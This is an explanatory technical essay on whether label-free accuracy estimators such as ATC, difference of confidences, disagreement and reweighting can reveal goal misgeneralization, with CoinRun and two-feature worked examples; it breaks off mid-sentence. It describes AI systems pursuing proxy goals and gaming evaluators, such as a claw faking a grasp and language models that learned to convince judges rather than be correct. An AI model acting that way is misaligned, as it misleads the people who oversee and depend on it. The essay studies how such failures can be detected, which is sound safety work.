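# What label-free accuracy estimates can and cannot show about goal misgeneralization

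## Estimating accuracy without labels, and learning the wrong goal

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and engineers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of fresh examples on which its answer matches the correct one (the label). That check works as long as the fresh examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, but the data a model receives in use often come from a different one. For example, a self-driving car may reach a city with different weather, or a hospital may buy a classifier trained on another hospital's patients. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Some researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy after a shift without labels. Others study goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its skills after a shift but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The question here is whether label-free accuracy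 estimates can reveal goal misgeneralization.

### Accuracy when nobody has the answers

Suppose a practitioner wants to run an X-ray classifier on images from a new hospital. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show why labels may be unavailable. To measure accuracy at the new hospital, someone would have to diagnose a new set of patients, and do it again after the next distribution shift. Privacy rules can also prevent access to labels. The practitioner does have labeled source data from the training distribution and unlabeled target data from the new one. A label-free estimator is any method that uses both datasets and the model to predict accuracy on the target data.

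Most estimators start from the model's confidence. For an input $x$, a classifier $f$ outputs a probability $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$. The class with the largest probability is its prediction, and that largest probability is its confidence. The simplest estimator, average confidence, takes the mean of this number over the target $T$:

$$\text{AC}_T = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\max_j f_j(x)\big].$$

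A model is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.8. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Modern neural networks are often overconfident, so their average confidence tends to overestimate their accuracy.

Guillory and colleagues proposed a correction, the difference of confidences, which compares average confidence on the source $S$ with average confidence on the target:

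$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T, \qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_T = \text{acc}_S - \text{DoC}.$$

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on the source, and its average confidence drops to 85% on the target. The estimate of target accuracy is 85% using average confidence alone and 80% using the difference of confidences. The second estimate subtracts the model's 5-point overconfidence on the source, measured using the source labels, from the first. It is therefore right only if the model is overconfident by the same amount on the target.

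Average thresholded confidence (ATC) replaces the average with a count. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced it in two steps. The first uses labeled source data to find a threshold $t$ such that the share of inputs scoring below it equals the model's error rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[\mathbb{1}[s(f(x))<t]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\big[\mathbb{1}[\arg\max_j f_j(x)\neq y]\big].$$

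Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a score for how sure the model is, either its confidence or the negative entropy of its output (which is high when the probability sits on a few classes). The second step keeps $t$ fixed and counts target inputs:

$$\widehat{\text{err}}_T = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\mathbb{1}[s(f(x))<t]\big], \qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_T = 1-\widehat{\text{err}}_T.$$

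With 92% accuracy on the source, $t$ is set so that 8% of source inputs score below it. If 27% of target inputs score below the same $t$, the estimated target accuracy is 73%. Garg and colleagues note that some threshold would always give the right answer on the target. It may not be the source threshold, but the case for ATC is that the source threshold worked well across a wide range of shifts in their experiments.

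A different family of estimators trains a second model. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, and measured how often the two networks $h$ and $h'$ gave different answers on unlabeled inputs:

$$\widehat{\text{err}}_T = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big].$$

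In principle, the disagreement rate could be far from the error rate. Two networks with error rate $\varepsilon$ may disagree anywhere from never, if they make identical mistakes, to $2\varepsilon$ of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that the two rates are nearly equal on several image datasets, and proved that they are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. To see why, suppose 70% of runs label a certain kind of image "cat" and 30% label it "dog". Two random runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of those images really are cats, so a random run errs with the same probability, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. But Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters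 most, and that checking calibration on new data requires the missing labels.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) observed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when the source and target accuracies of many networks fall on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of those networks agree on source and on target also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the agreement line and use it to predict a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

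*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's raw scores (logits) before they are converted into probabilities, arguing that the conversion discards information. The benchmark *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods work on some shifts, such as synthetic image corruptions, but not on all. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods draw all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions are themselves biased under shift, so it adds a large pretrained model as an outside reference. Its criticism fits disagreement a little loosely, since disagreement needs a second network, but that network learned from the same data and may well have picked up the same bias.

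### Keeping the skill, changing the goal

The standard illustration of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Each level is randomly generated, and an agent trained on 100,000 of them, so it could not rely on memorized moves. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the episode. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot.

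At least two goals fit this training perfectly: get the coin, or reach the right-hand end. The second is a proxy, a goal that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it later. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on.

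To make "acts capably" precise they borrow a distinction between agents and devices. An agent behaves as if it were maximizing some reward function $R$; a device simply follows a fixed rule $d$ for responding to what is in front of it. Given a trajectory $\tau$ (a record of states and actions), one computes how probable it is under each hypothesis, averaging over all candidate rewards and all candidate rules with prior weights $\eta$:

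$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories. The paper concedes that the sums are intractable for anything as complex as a video game, and that a sensible prior over rewards is hard to write down. It does the calculation on a 20-by-20 grid, using scripted trajectories instead of trained agents. A script that walks to where the goal used to be gets a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent, and so does a script that walks to the goal wherever it is. A script that wanders at random unless it happens on a memorized path gets 0.07. So the test for goal-directedness, which needs no labels, separates competence from incompetence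 but gives the right goal and the wrong one the same score. Telling those two apart requires the other half of the definition, low reward, which can be applied only by someone who knows the reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of goal misgeneralization that does not depend on reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to have an inner representation of a goal or a desire to pursue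 it. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it leaves open how much tuning counts as a little.

The two definitions give different results for an agent that competently runs to the wall but could not learn to recognize a coin anywhere else without long retraining. This is goal misgeneralization under the first definition but a capability failure under the second, because the agent lacks a skill that the intended goal requires. The plainer kind of capability failure is a general loss of skill that leaves the model unable to pursue any goal effectively. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces the contrast to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018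 called incapable failures benign and capable ones malign.

The difference also affects which remedies work. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts the reward for each outcome. Improving the first part should fix incompetence, but if the second is systematically wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

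Reward misspecification is another separate failure, which people often confuse with goal misgeneralization because both end in unwanted behavior. A reward is misspecified when it does not match what the designers actually want. In an example that Ngo and colleagues retell, human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a language-model case in which feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct but no better at being correct. In these cases the model scores high on the flawed reward, and labels drawn from that reward would not expose the failure because they carry the same flaw. Labels would expose goal misgeneralization, because a misgeneralizing model scores low on the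 reward they are drawn from, which may be perfectly sound.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show when training can fail to rule out the proxy. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy there is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and that on each of these some proxy-chasing policy loses more than $C$ in true reward. If total reward per level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its training score is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can stop at this one, which may fall short by more than $\beta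 C$ in deployment. In the basic CoinRun set-up, $\alpha$ is zero. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar lemma for two goals that have exactly the same best policies in all training conditions but diverge sharply outside them. Both results show only that training can produce the wrong goal. How likely this is depends on which solutions the learning algorithm tends to find first, which neither result models.

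### Two claims in one

It is tempting to conclude that label-free accuracy estimates cannot detect goal misgeneralization. That sentence contains two claims, and they can come out differently.

A score that measures only skill cannot show which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues count capability failures in CoinRun as episodes in which the agent dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the right-hand wall could both have a count of zero. No amount of data, labeled or unlabeled, would distinguish them by this count, because reaching either goal counts as success.

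Shah and colleagues treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs, which may be classes or actions. The intended labeling $f^*$ gives the output the designers want for every input, including inputs that never came up in training. Accuracy can then be defined as the share of inputs on which the model matches $f^*$. An agent that runs past the coin is wrong at the points where it should have stopped or turned back, so its accuracy on those inputs is low. Averaging over single actions can hide these errors, because most of the jumps along the way are the same for the intended and learned goals. The failure is easy to see if each level counts as one input, with "gets the coin" as the correct outcome.

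The same framework applies to classifiers. Shah and colleagues reinterpret a study of pneumonia detection in which the model was more likely to report the disease on images from hospitals with sicker patients. The model can be described as relying on a spurious feature, an input feature that predicts the label in training but does not determine it, or as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting the hospital. This is the same as the practitioner's X-ray problem, and it makes tests of estimators on ordinary classifiers relevant to the question about goals. The analogy has limits. Langosco and colleagues consider capability and goal hard to separate in supervised learning, whereas in reinforcement learning they correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works and understanding what earns reward.

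So there is an accuracy that would expose the wrong goal, but the estimation claim is that nobody can recover it from the model's outputs without labels. In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it leaves at night, then books the one with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she likes cheap, direct, daytime flights. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2 instead. Both sets of weights reproduce her past choices, because each time the direct flight was also an expensive night flight, and she took it to avoid a stop.

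In an extension of the example, the assistant chooses between two direct flights, one by day at a cost of 3 and one by night at a cost of 9. These score −3 and −12 under Alice's weights but 3 and 11 under the assistant's, so the assistant books the night flight and its true accuracy here is zero. If it turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, as is usual, its confidence is above 0.999, higher than on either training case. Average confidence and the difference of confidences therefore both put its accuracy at almost 100%. ATC gives exactly 100%, because the assistant made no errors on the training cases and the threshold therefore has to lie below both training confidences.

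The accuracy of the disagreement estimate depends on which weights the second training run learns. If it learned Alice's own weights, it would book the daytime flight, and the disagreement rate would give the correct error of 100%. If it learned 0.999, −5 and 2, which fit the past choices equally well, it would also book the night flight, and the estimated error would be 0%. One invented example proves nothing general about estimators, but it shows that the estimation claim needs a proof of what source labels and unlabeled target data leave undetermined, and tests of how often training runs that share a proxy also share its mistakes.

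## What unlabeled data can settle: a proof and a worked example

The flight-booking assistant went wrong because Alice's past choices fitted two sets of weights, and neither those choices nor the new flights showed which set was hers. In the paper that introduced ATC, Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this result that applies to every label-free estimator. They also gave a two-feature model, simple enough to check by hand, in which ATC recovers the true accuracy of a classifier that relies on a spurious feature. Whether ATC succeeds depends on details of the source data and the classifier, which can be changed one at a time in the model.

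### When the data determine the accuracy

Let $p_S(x,y)$ be the source distribution over inputs and labels, $p_T(x)$ the target distribution over inputs, and $p_T(y\mid x)$ the probability of each label given an input on the target. A practitioner with unlimited labeled source data and unlabeled target data would know $p_S(x,y)$ and $p_T(x)$ exactly, but would never have observed $p_T(y\mid x)$. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the data, however much data there is. Garg and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that, without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if $p_S(x,y)$ and $p_T(x)$ determine a unique $p_T(y\mid x)$.

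One half of the proposition is easy to prove. If the data determine the target labels, comparing the model's answers with those labels gives its accuracy.

For the other half, suppose that two label distributions, $q_1$ and $q_2$, both fit everything the practitioner knows. Say there are two classes, 0 and 1. Take the classifier that answers 1 wherever $q_1(1\mid x)>q_2(1\mid x)$ and answers 0 everywhere else. Its accuracy is higher if $q_1$ is the truth than if $q_2$ is, and the gap is

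$$\text{acc}_{q_1}-\text{acc}_{q_2}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\,|q_1(1\mid x)-q_2(1\mid x)|\,\big].$$

This is above zero whenever $q_1$ and $q_2$ differ on some part of the target. The same data are then compatible with two different accuracies for this classifier, and more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

The proposition covers arbitrary classifiers, so it allows some exceptions. Suppose an X-ray shows either a fracture or a tumor, nobody knows which, and the model classifies the bone as healthy. We know the model is wrong without knowing the true label. Such exceptions don't help with goal misgeneralization, where the open question is whether the model's own answer is correct.

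It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, but a hypothetical clinic can also illustrate it. Half of the clinic's patients have an infection, and 90% of them cough, as do 30% of the uninfected patients. A simple model diagnoses an infection in everyone who coughs and is wrong for 20% of patients. At a new clinic, only 42% of patients cough, compared with 60% at the old one.

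Perhaps coughing has become less common but still means the same thing, so that 75% of patients who cough are infected, as are 12.5% of those who don't. The error rate is then 0.42 × 25% + 0.58 × 12.5%, or about 18%. Or perhaps infection has become rarer, and infected and uninfected people each cough as often as before. Then 20% of patients are infected, and the error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. The labeled data from the old clinic and the unlabeled data from the new one are identical in both cases, so an estimator that is right in one case must be wrong in the other. The data don't even show whether the error rate has risen or fallen from the original 20%.

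### Two goals, one dataset

The argument is simpler for goal misgeneralization because the labels follow a fixed rule. In CoinRun, we can treat each level as an input and the place where the agent should go as its label. The intended labeling $f^*$ gives the coin's location, and a second labeling $g$ gives the right-hand end of the level. These are the same place in every training level, so the source labels would be the same if the designers had wanted the agent to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. The target levels would also be the same, since they come without labels.

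Now suppose the trained agent always goes to the right-hand end. If $g$ is what the designers want, its error rate is zero. If $f^*$ is what they want, its error rate is $d$, the share of target levels in which the coin is somewhere else. Any estimator is a procedure applied to the source data, the target inputs and the model. All of these are the same under either goal, so the estimate $\hat e$ is the same as well, and it must be far from the truth for at least one of the goals:

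$$\max\big(|\hat e-0|,\;|\hat e-d|\big)\;\ge\;\frac{d}{2}.$$

If the coin is away from the end in 80% of the target levels, every estimate is wrong by at least 40 percentage points for one of the two goals. The same minimum applies to the average error of an estimator that makes random choices.

This holds even for an estimator with full access to the network's weights. A researcher who studies the weights might discover that the agent heads for the right-hand end. That would be useful, but the weights are the same whether or not the designers wanted the agent to go there.

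An estimator that happened to return $d$ would still be correct for designers who wanted the coin, but the argument implies that its success would depend on something besides the data, such as a belief that designers seldom want agents to run to walls. Such a belief can be reasonable. A person can also supply the missing information directly, which is easy in CoinRun because a line of code can check whether the agent touched the coin. The impossibility matters more where checking an answer takes more work, as it does for the X-rays at the new hospital.

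### Overlap between source and target

One well-known assumption does make estimation possible. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Garg and colleagues combine this with a condition on support, meaning the set of inputs that can occur: every input that can occur on the target must also be able to occur on the source. The source labels then determine the target labels, and Proposition 1 allows an estimate. To compute it, one counts the model's errors on the source and gives more weight to inputs that are more common on the target. If $\hat y(x)$ is the model's answer, then

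$$\text{err}_T=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x)\neq y]\right].$$

Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are under 60, and its X-ray classifier is wrong for 5% of them and 20% of the older patients, for an overall error rate of 8%. At a new hospital, only 30% of patients are under 60. To estimate the error rate there, we weight each of the old hospital's errors by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for younger patients and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for older ones, which gives 15.5%. We can calculate this without diagnosing anyone at the new hospital because the old one has already diagnosed enough patients in both age groups.

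Goal misgeneralization automatically satisfies half of this assumption. What the designers want from an agent in a given level is the same whether the level comes from training or deployment, so one intended labeling function covers both. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025), a paper on bounding target error, also assumes a single true labeling across source and target, and says this holds in most practical cases. The other half of the assumption, overlap, fails. If no training level has the coin away from the wall, then $p_S(x)=0$ for every level that does, and the ratio in the formula has a zero in the denominator. There are no source errors on those levels to reweight.

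In practice overlap is a matter of degree. A bell curve is above zero everywhere, so two bell curves always overlap in the strict sense, even if their centers are so far apart that one would never see a shared example. Mishra and Liu therefore count an input as part of the overlap only if its density exceeds some minimum $\alpha$ in both distributions:

$$\mathcal{D}_\alpha=\{x:\;p_S(x)>\alpha,\;p_T(x)>\alpha\}.$$

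An example from CoinRun shows the practical reason for a minimum. Suppose 1 in 1,000 training levels has a displaced coin, and half of the target levels do. Among 10,000 labeled source levels, about ten have a displaced coin, and each must count 500 times. One more failure among those ten raises the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points, so the estimate is very noisy even though the accuracy is identifiable in principle.

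Mishra and Liu assume that, inside the overlap, the classifier disagrees with the true labels no more often on the target than on the source. They reason that the classifier saw plenty of source examples there, and in their experiments on randomly generated data the difference between the two rates stayed close to zero. The assumption is plausible, but it does not cover inputs outside the overlap, where an intended goal and a perfectly matched proxy differ.

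Even so, unlabeled data can show how much is at stake outside the overlap. Let $e_c$ be the share of all target inputs that are covered by the source and that the model gets wrong, and let $u$ be the share of target inputs that never occur on the source. If the labeling is the same for both distributions, then

$$e_c\;\le\;\text{err}_T\;\le\;e_c+u.$$

Reweighting the source labels gives $e_c$, and finding $u$ requires only recognizing which target inputs are new. Mishra and Liu do something close to this by training a domain classifier, a second model that tries to tell source inputs from target inputs. It separates them well only where they do not overlap. In CoinRun, such a model could learn to pick out every level with a displaced coin. The designers would then know that the agent was entering unfamiliar conditions and, from the interval, how much accuracy they could lose as a result,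 but they would not know whether the agent runs past the coin or goes to get it.

Closing the gap requires labeled examples in which the goals differ. Training on such examples also makes the agent less likely to learn the wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue the coin in the test levels. The estimate is therefore hardest to get in set-ups that lack these examples, which are also where the agent is most likely to learn the wrong goal.

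### Inferring the goal from behavior

A similar ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer from an agent's behavior which reward function it is maximizing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why there may be no unique answer. Representational unidentifiability comes from the way rewards are written down. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, never changes what the agent should do, and a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behavior equally good. Amin and Singh regard this as unavoidable but superficial. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions both fit the behavior observed so far but would lead to different behavior elsewhere.

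In the worked example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square marked x. Perhaps x is the only rewarding square, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Both explanations fit every move the agent makes. An experimenter can distinguish them by rearranging the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y has value. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which roughly indicates how much less y is worth.

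In general, an environment $E$ and the policy $\pi$ observed there leave a set $K(E,\pi)$ of rewards under which $\pi$ is optimal. After $n$ environments, the rewards that remain are those in every set:

$$K=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}K(E^i,\pi^i).$$

If the experimenter can rearrange the environment freely, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. To find the most rewarding state, the experimenter pairs the states off and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other, which eliminates half of the candidates each time. The experimenter can find the least rewarding state the same way. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the state's value is clear. With 100 states and a precision of 1% of the range of rewards, this takes about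 21 environments. By contrast, Amin and Singh tested methods that saw only one maze, on 10-by-10 grids where the highest reward was 10. Even the best method was off by more than 5 on its worst square.

Langosco and colleagues cite this work and say that a similar problem arises in ordinary reinforcement learning when features that predict reward in training no longer occur together later. CoinRun training is like the single maze, and moving the coin is like rearranging the walls. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that the ambiguity remains even if a human and an agent work together on only one task, and that removing it takes several tasks.

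The comparison is limited because the unknown in inverse reinforcement learning is the agent's reward, while the unknown in a label-free accuracy estimate is what the designers want. Someone who watches an agent run past a hundred displaced coins can infer without labels that it is not pursuing coins, but cannot learn from this whether the designers wanted it to. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent behaves optimally for one fixed reward in every environment. A trained network may not, especially after a shift, so its behavior can be harder to interpret.

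### A classifier with two features

Proposition 1 gives the conditions under which accuracy is identifiable, but it doesn't show whether a particular estimator will find it. To study that, Garg and colleagues analyze ATC on a model with two features. The sign of the intended feature $x_1$ determines the label. Let its size $|x_1|$ be uniform between 1 and 3. The spurious feature $x_2$ is either +1 or −1. An input is aligned if the two features have the same sign and misaligned otherwise.

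The classifier computes $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predicts the class from the sign of $z$. Its confidence, $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$, always rises with $|z|$, so we can apply ATC directly to $|z|$ and get the same estimate. This follows from a proof by Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC depends only on the order in which a score ranks the inputs. They also proved that with two classes, maximum confidence, negative entropy and several other common scores all rank inputs in the same order.

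In case A the weights are (1, 4), and the features are aligned in 90% of the source and 50% of the target. On an aligned input both features push $z$ in the same direction, so the answer is right and $|z|=|x_1|+4$, which lies between 5 and 7. On a misaligned input the spurious feature outweighs the intended one, so the answer is wrong and $|z|=4-|x_1|$, which lies between 1 and 3. The source error rate is therefore 10%, and ATC sets its threshold so that 10% of source inputs fall below it. Any threshold between 3 and 5 works. 50% of target inputs fall below that threshold, so ATC correctly estimates a target error rate of 50%.

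In this case the spurious feature decides every answer. But the intended feature still favors a different answer on misaligned inputs, which lowers the model's confidence, and ATC detects the failure by counting those inputs.

Theorem 1 of Garg and colleagues generalizes the result. For any classifier with $w_1>0$, and any degree of alignment on the target, ATC with maximum confidence converges to the true target accuracy as the samples grow. The source must contain some misaligned inputs. To see why, take $w_2>0$, let $m_S$ and $m_T$ be the shares of misaligned inputs on the source and target, and let $e$ be the share of misaligned inputs that the classifier gets wrong. All of its errors are on misaligned inputs, and every aligned input has a higher $|z|$ than any of these errors. ATC can therefore choose a threshold $t$ that no aligned input falls below and that satisfies

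$$m_S\,P(|z|<t\mid\text{misaligned})=m_S\,e.$$

Dividing both sides by $m_S$ removes the alignment from the equation, so the same threshold is correct for any mixture of aligned and misaligned inputs. On the target, ATC estimates the error rate as $m_T\,e$, which is correct. The proof uses both conditions. The division requires $m_S \neq 0$, and if $w_1=0$, every input has the same $|z|$, so no threshold can separate them.

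ATC can count the errors correctly without identifying which answers are wrong. With weights (1, 2), the classifier is wrong on a misaligned input only if $|x_1|$ is below 2, so it gets half of the misaligned inputs wrong. These errors make up 5% of the source in case A's mixture, and ATC sets the threshold at $|z|=0.5$. On the target it estimates an error rate of 25%, which is the true rate. The estimate is correct because two mistakes cancel. The classifier is right on half of the inputs below the threshold, and half of its errors lie above it.

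The cancellation depends on the sizes of the intended feature staying the same from source to target. Garg and colleagues note that ATC overestimates accuracy if the range of these sizes shrinks on the target. Suppose $|x_1|$ on the target lies between 1 and 2. The classifier with weights (1, 2) is then wrong on every misaligned input, so its true error rate is 50%, but ATC still estimates 25%. Every target input in this variant also occurs on the source, so the classifier's target accuracy is identifiable, and the reweighting formula would estimate it correctly.

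Reweighting works in case A too. Misaligned inputs make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, so each source error counts five times, which again gives 50%. But case A is in a sense too easy, because the source already contains labeled examples in which the intended and spurious features conflict, and the classifier fails on all of them. An engineer who looked through these errors would see that the classifier relies on the spurious feature before it was used on the target.

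### The same classifier when the proxy fits perfectly

Cases B and C are not in the paper. They use the paper's model but align the features in all of the source, as the coin and the wall are aligned in CoinRun. Theorem 1 rules out this full alignment. The target is unchanged, with half of its inputs misaligned.

Case B keeps the weights (1, 4). The classifier now makes no errors on the source, and every source input has $|z|$ between 5 and 7. ATC needs a threshold with 0% of source inputs below it, and anything from 0 to 5 will do. The estimated target error depends entirely on the choice:

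$$\widehat{\text{err}}_T=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } 0\le t\le 1,\\ (t-1)/4 & \text{if } 1<t<3,\\ 50\% & \text{if } 3\le t\le 5.\end{cases}$$

The true error rate is 50%. The estimates range from 0 to 50%. The overlap argument gives the same interval, because the model makes no errors on the covered half of the target and the other half is new.

In practice, the threshold depends on the software. Maaz and colleagues describe a version of ATC that picks its threshold from the scores observed on the source. The lowest of these is about 5, so the estimated accuracy is close to 50%, which happens to be right. ISTI-CNR's *ATC helper*, a short Python implementation, starts with a threshold of 0 and changes it only if another value brings the number of inputs below the threshold closer to the number of errors. With no source errors, 0 already fits perfectly, so the threshold stays there. Maximum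 confidence is never below 0.5, so the program would report an accuracy of 100%. With negative entropy, which here is always below 0, it would report 0%. These three estimates for the same classifier and dataset differ because of a default value unrelated to the classifier's goal.

The version that got case B right can fail on a different classifier. Consider one with weights (1, 1), trained on the same fully aligned source. A learning method that puts its decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example would give the two features equal weight. On misaligned inputs $|z|=|x_1|-1$, which lies between 0 and 2, and the intended feature outweighs the other, so every answer is right. On the source, $|z|$ lies between 2 and 4. A threshold at the lowest source score is therefore 2, and ATC estimates an error rate of 50% when the true rate is zero. With this threshold, ATC counts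 the inputs on which confidence is lower than on any source input. Such low confidence shows that the two features conflict, but not which one determined the answer.

In case C the weights are (0, 1), so the classifier ignores the intended feature, and $|z|=1$ for every input, aligned or not. The classifier gets every source input right, so any threshold up to 1 fits, and no target input falls below it. ATC's estimated error is therefore zero, while the true error rate is 50%. The disagreement estimate would also be zero if the second network had learned the same feature, for example with weights (0, 2).

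Case C breaks both of the theorem's conditions. We can restore one of them by supposing that the weights are (0, 1) but only 90% of source inputs are aligned. The source then contains labeled examples of conflict, and reweighting the errors on them gives the correct estimate, 50%. ATC still fails. The classifier is wrong on 10% of the source, so ATC needs a threshold with 10% of source inputs below it. But all inputs have the same score, so any threshold has either all of them or none of them below it. None is closer to 10%, so ATC again estimates an accuracy of 100%.

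The table gives each method's estimate of target accuracy, using the formulas for average confidence and the difference of confidences from the previous section.

| Weights | Source inputs aligned | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | Reweighted source errors | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), case A | 90% | 93% | 85% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 4), case B | 100% | 93% | 94% | 50% to 100% | undefined | 50% |
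| (0, 1), case C | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% | undefined | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 90% | 73% | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Average confidence comes closest to the true accuracy in case C, but only by accident. Multiplying the weights by 10 leaves every answer the same but raises average confidence above 99.99%.

The source must contain labeled examples on which the intended and learned goals conflict, or nothing in the data determines the accuracy. ATC can use those examples only if the classifier's confidence still responds to the intended feature. Low confidence can then reveal that the classifier has learned the wrong goal, provided that its errors on the source have set the threshold.

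A misgeneralizing CoinRun agent trained only on levels with the coin at the wall matches either case B or case C. We can't tell which from the agent running past displaced coins, because a coin could lower its confidence in moving right without changing its choice. In both cases, half of the target data is visibly unlike anything in the source data, which is enough to justify refusing to give an estimate if the method allows it.

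## Certificates that can refuse: testable learning with distribution shift

In case B of the two-feature example, half of the target was unlike anything in the source, yet different versions of ATC returned accuracies of 0%, 50% and 100%. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a TDS learner, which receives labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and either accepts and outputs a classifier guaranteed to have low error on the target, or refuses. When the source never separates the intended feature from the proxy, any such learner must refuse almost every time. These refusals qualify the claim that label-free methods cannot detect goal misgeneralization, although the learner refuses whether or not a model has learned the wrong goal.

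### Soundness and completeness

The user of a TDS learner first picks a hypothesis class $\mathcal{C}$, the set of labeling functions that the learner will consider. A typical choice is halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. In the simplest setting, called realizable, some function $f$ in the class gives the correct label for every source and target input. The user also picks an error allowance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The learner must then meet two conditions:

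- **Soundness.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learner accepts, its classifier $\hat f$ satisfies $\Pr_{x\sim T}[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)]\le\epsilon$.
- **Completeness.** If source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Each condition is easy to meet alone, since an algorithm that always refuses is sound and one that always accepts is complete. Soundness is demanding because it has to hold for every $f$ in the class and every target distribution.

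A TDS learner trains its own classifier, so it does not directly check a model that someone already has. But if it accepts, checking the other model is easy. Let $m$ be the existing model. Since $\hat f$ is wrong on at most $\epsilon$ of the target,

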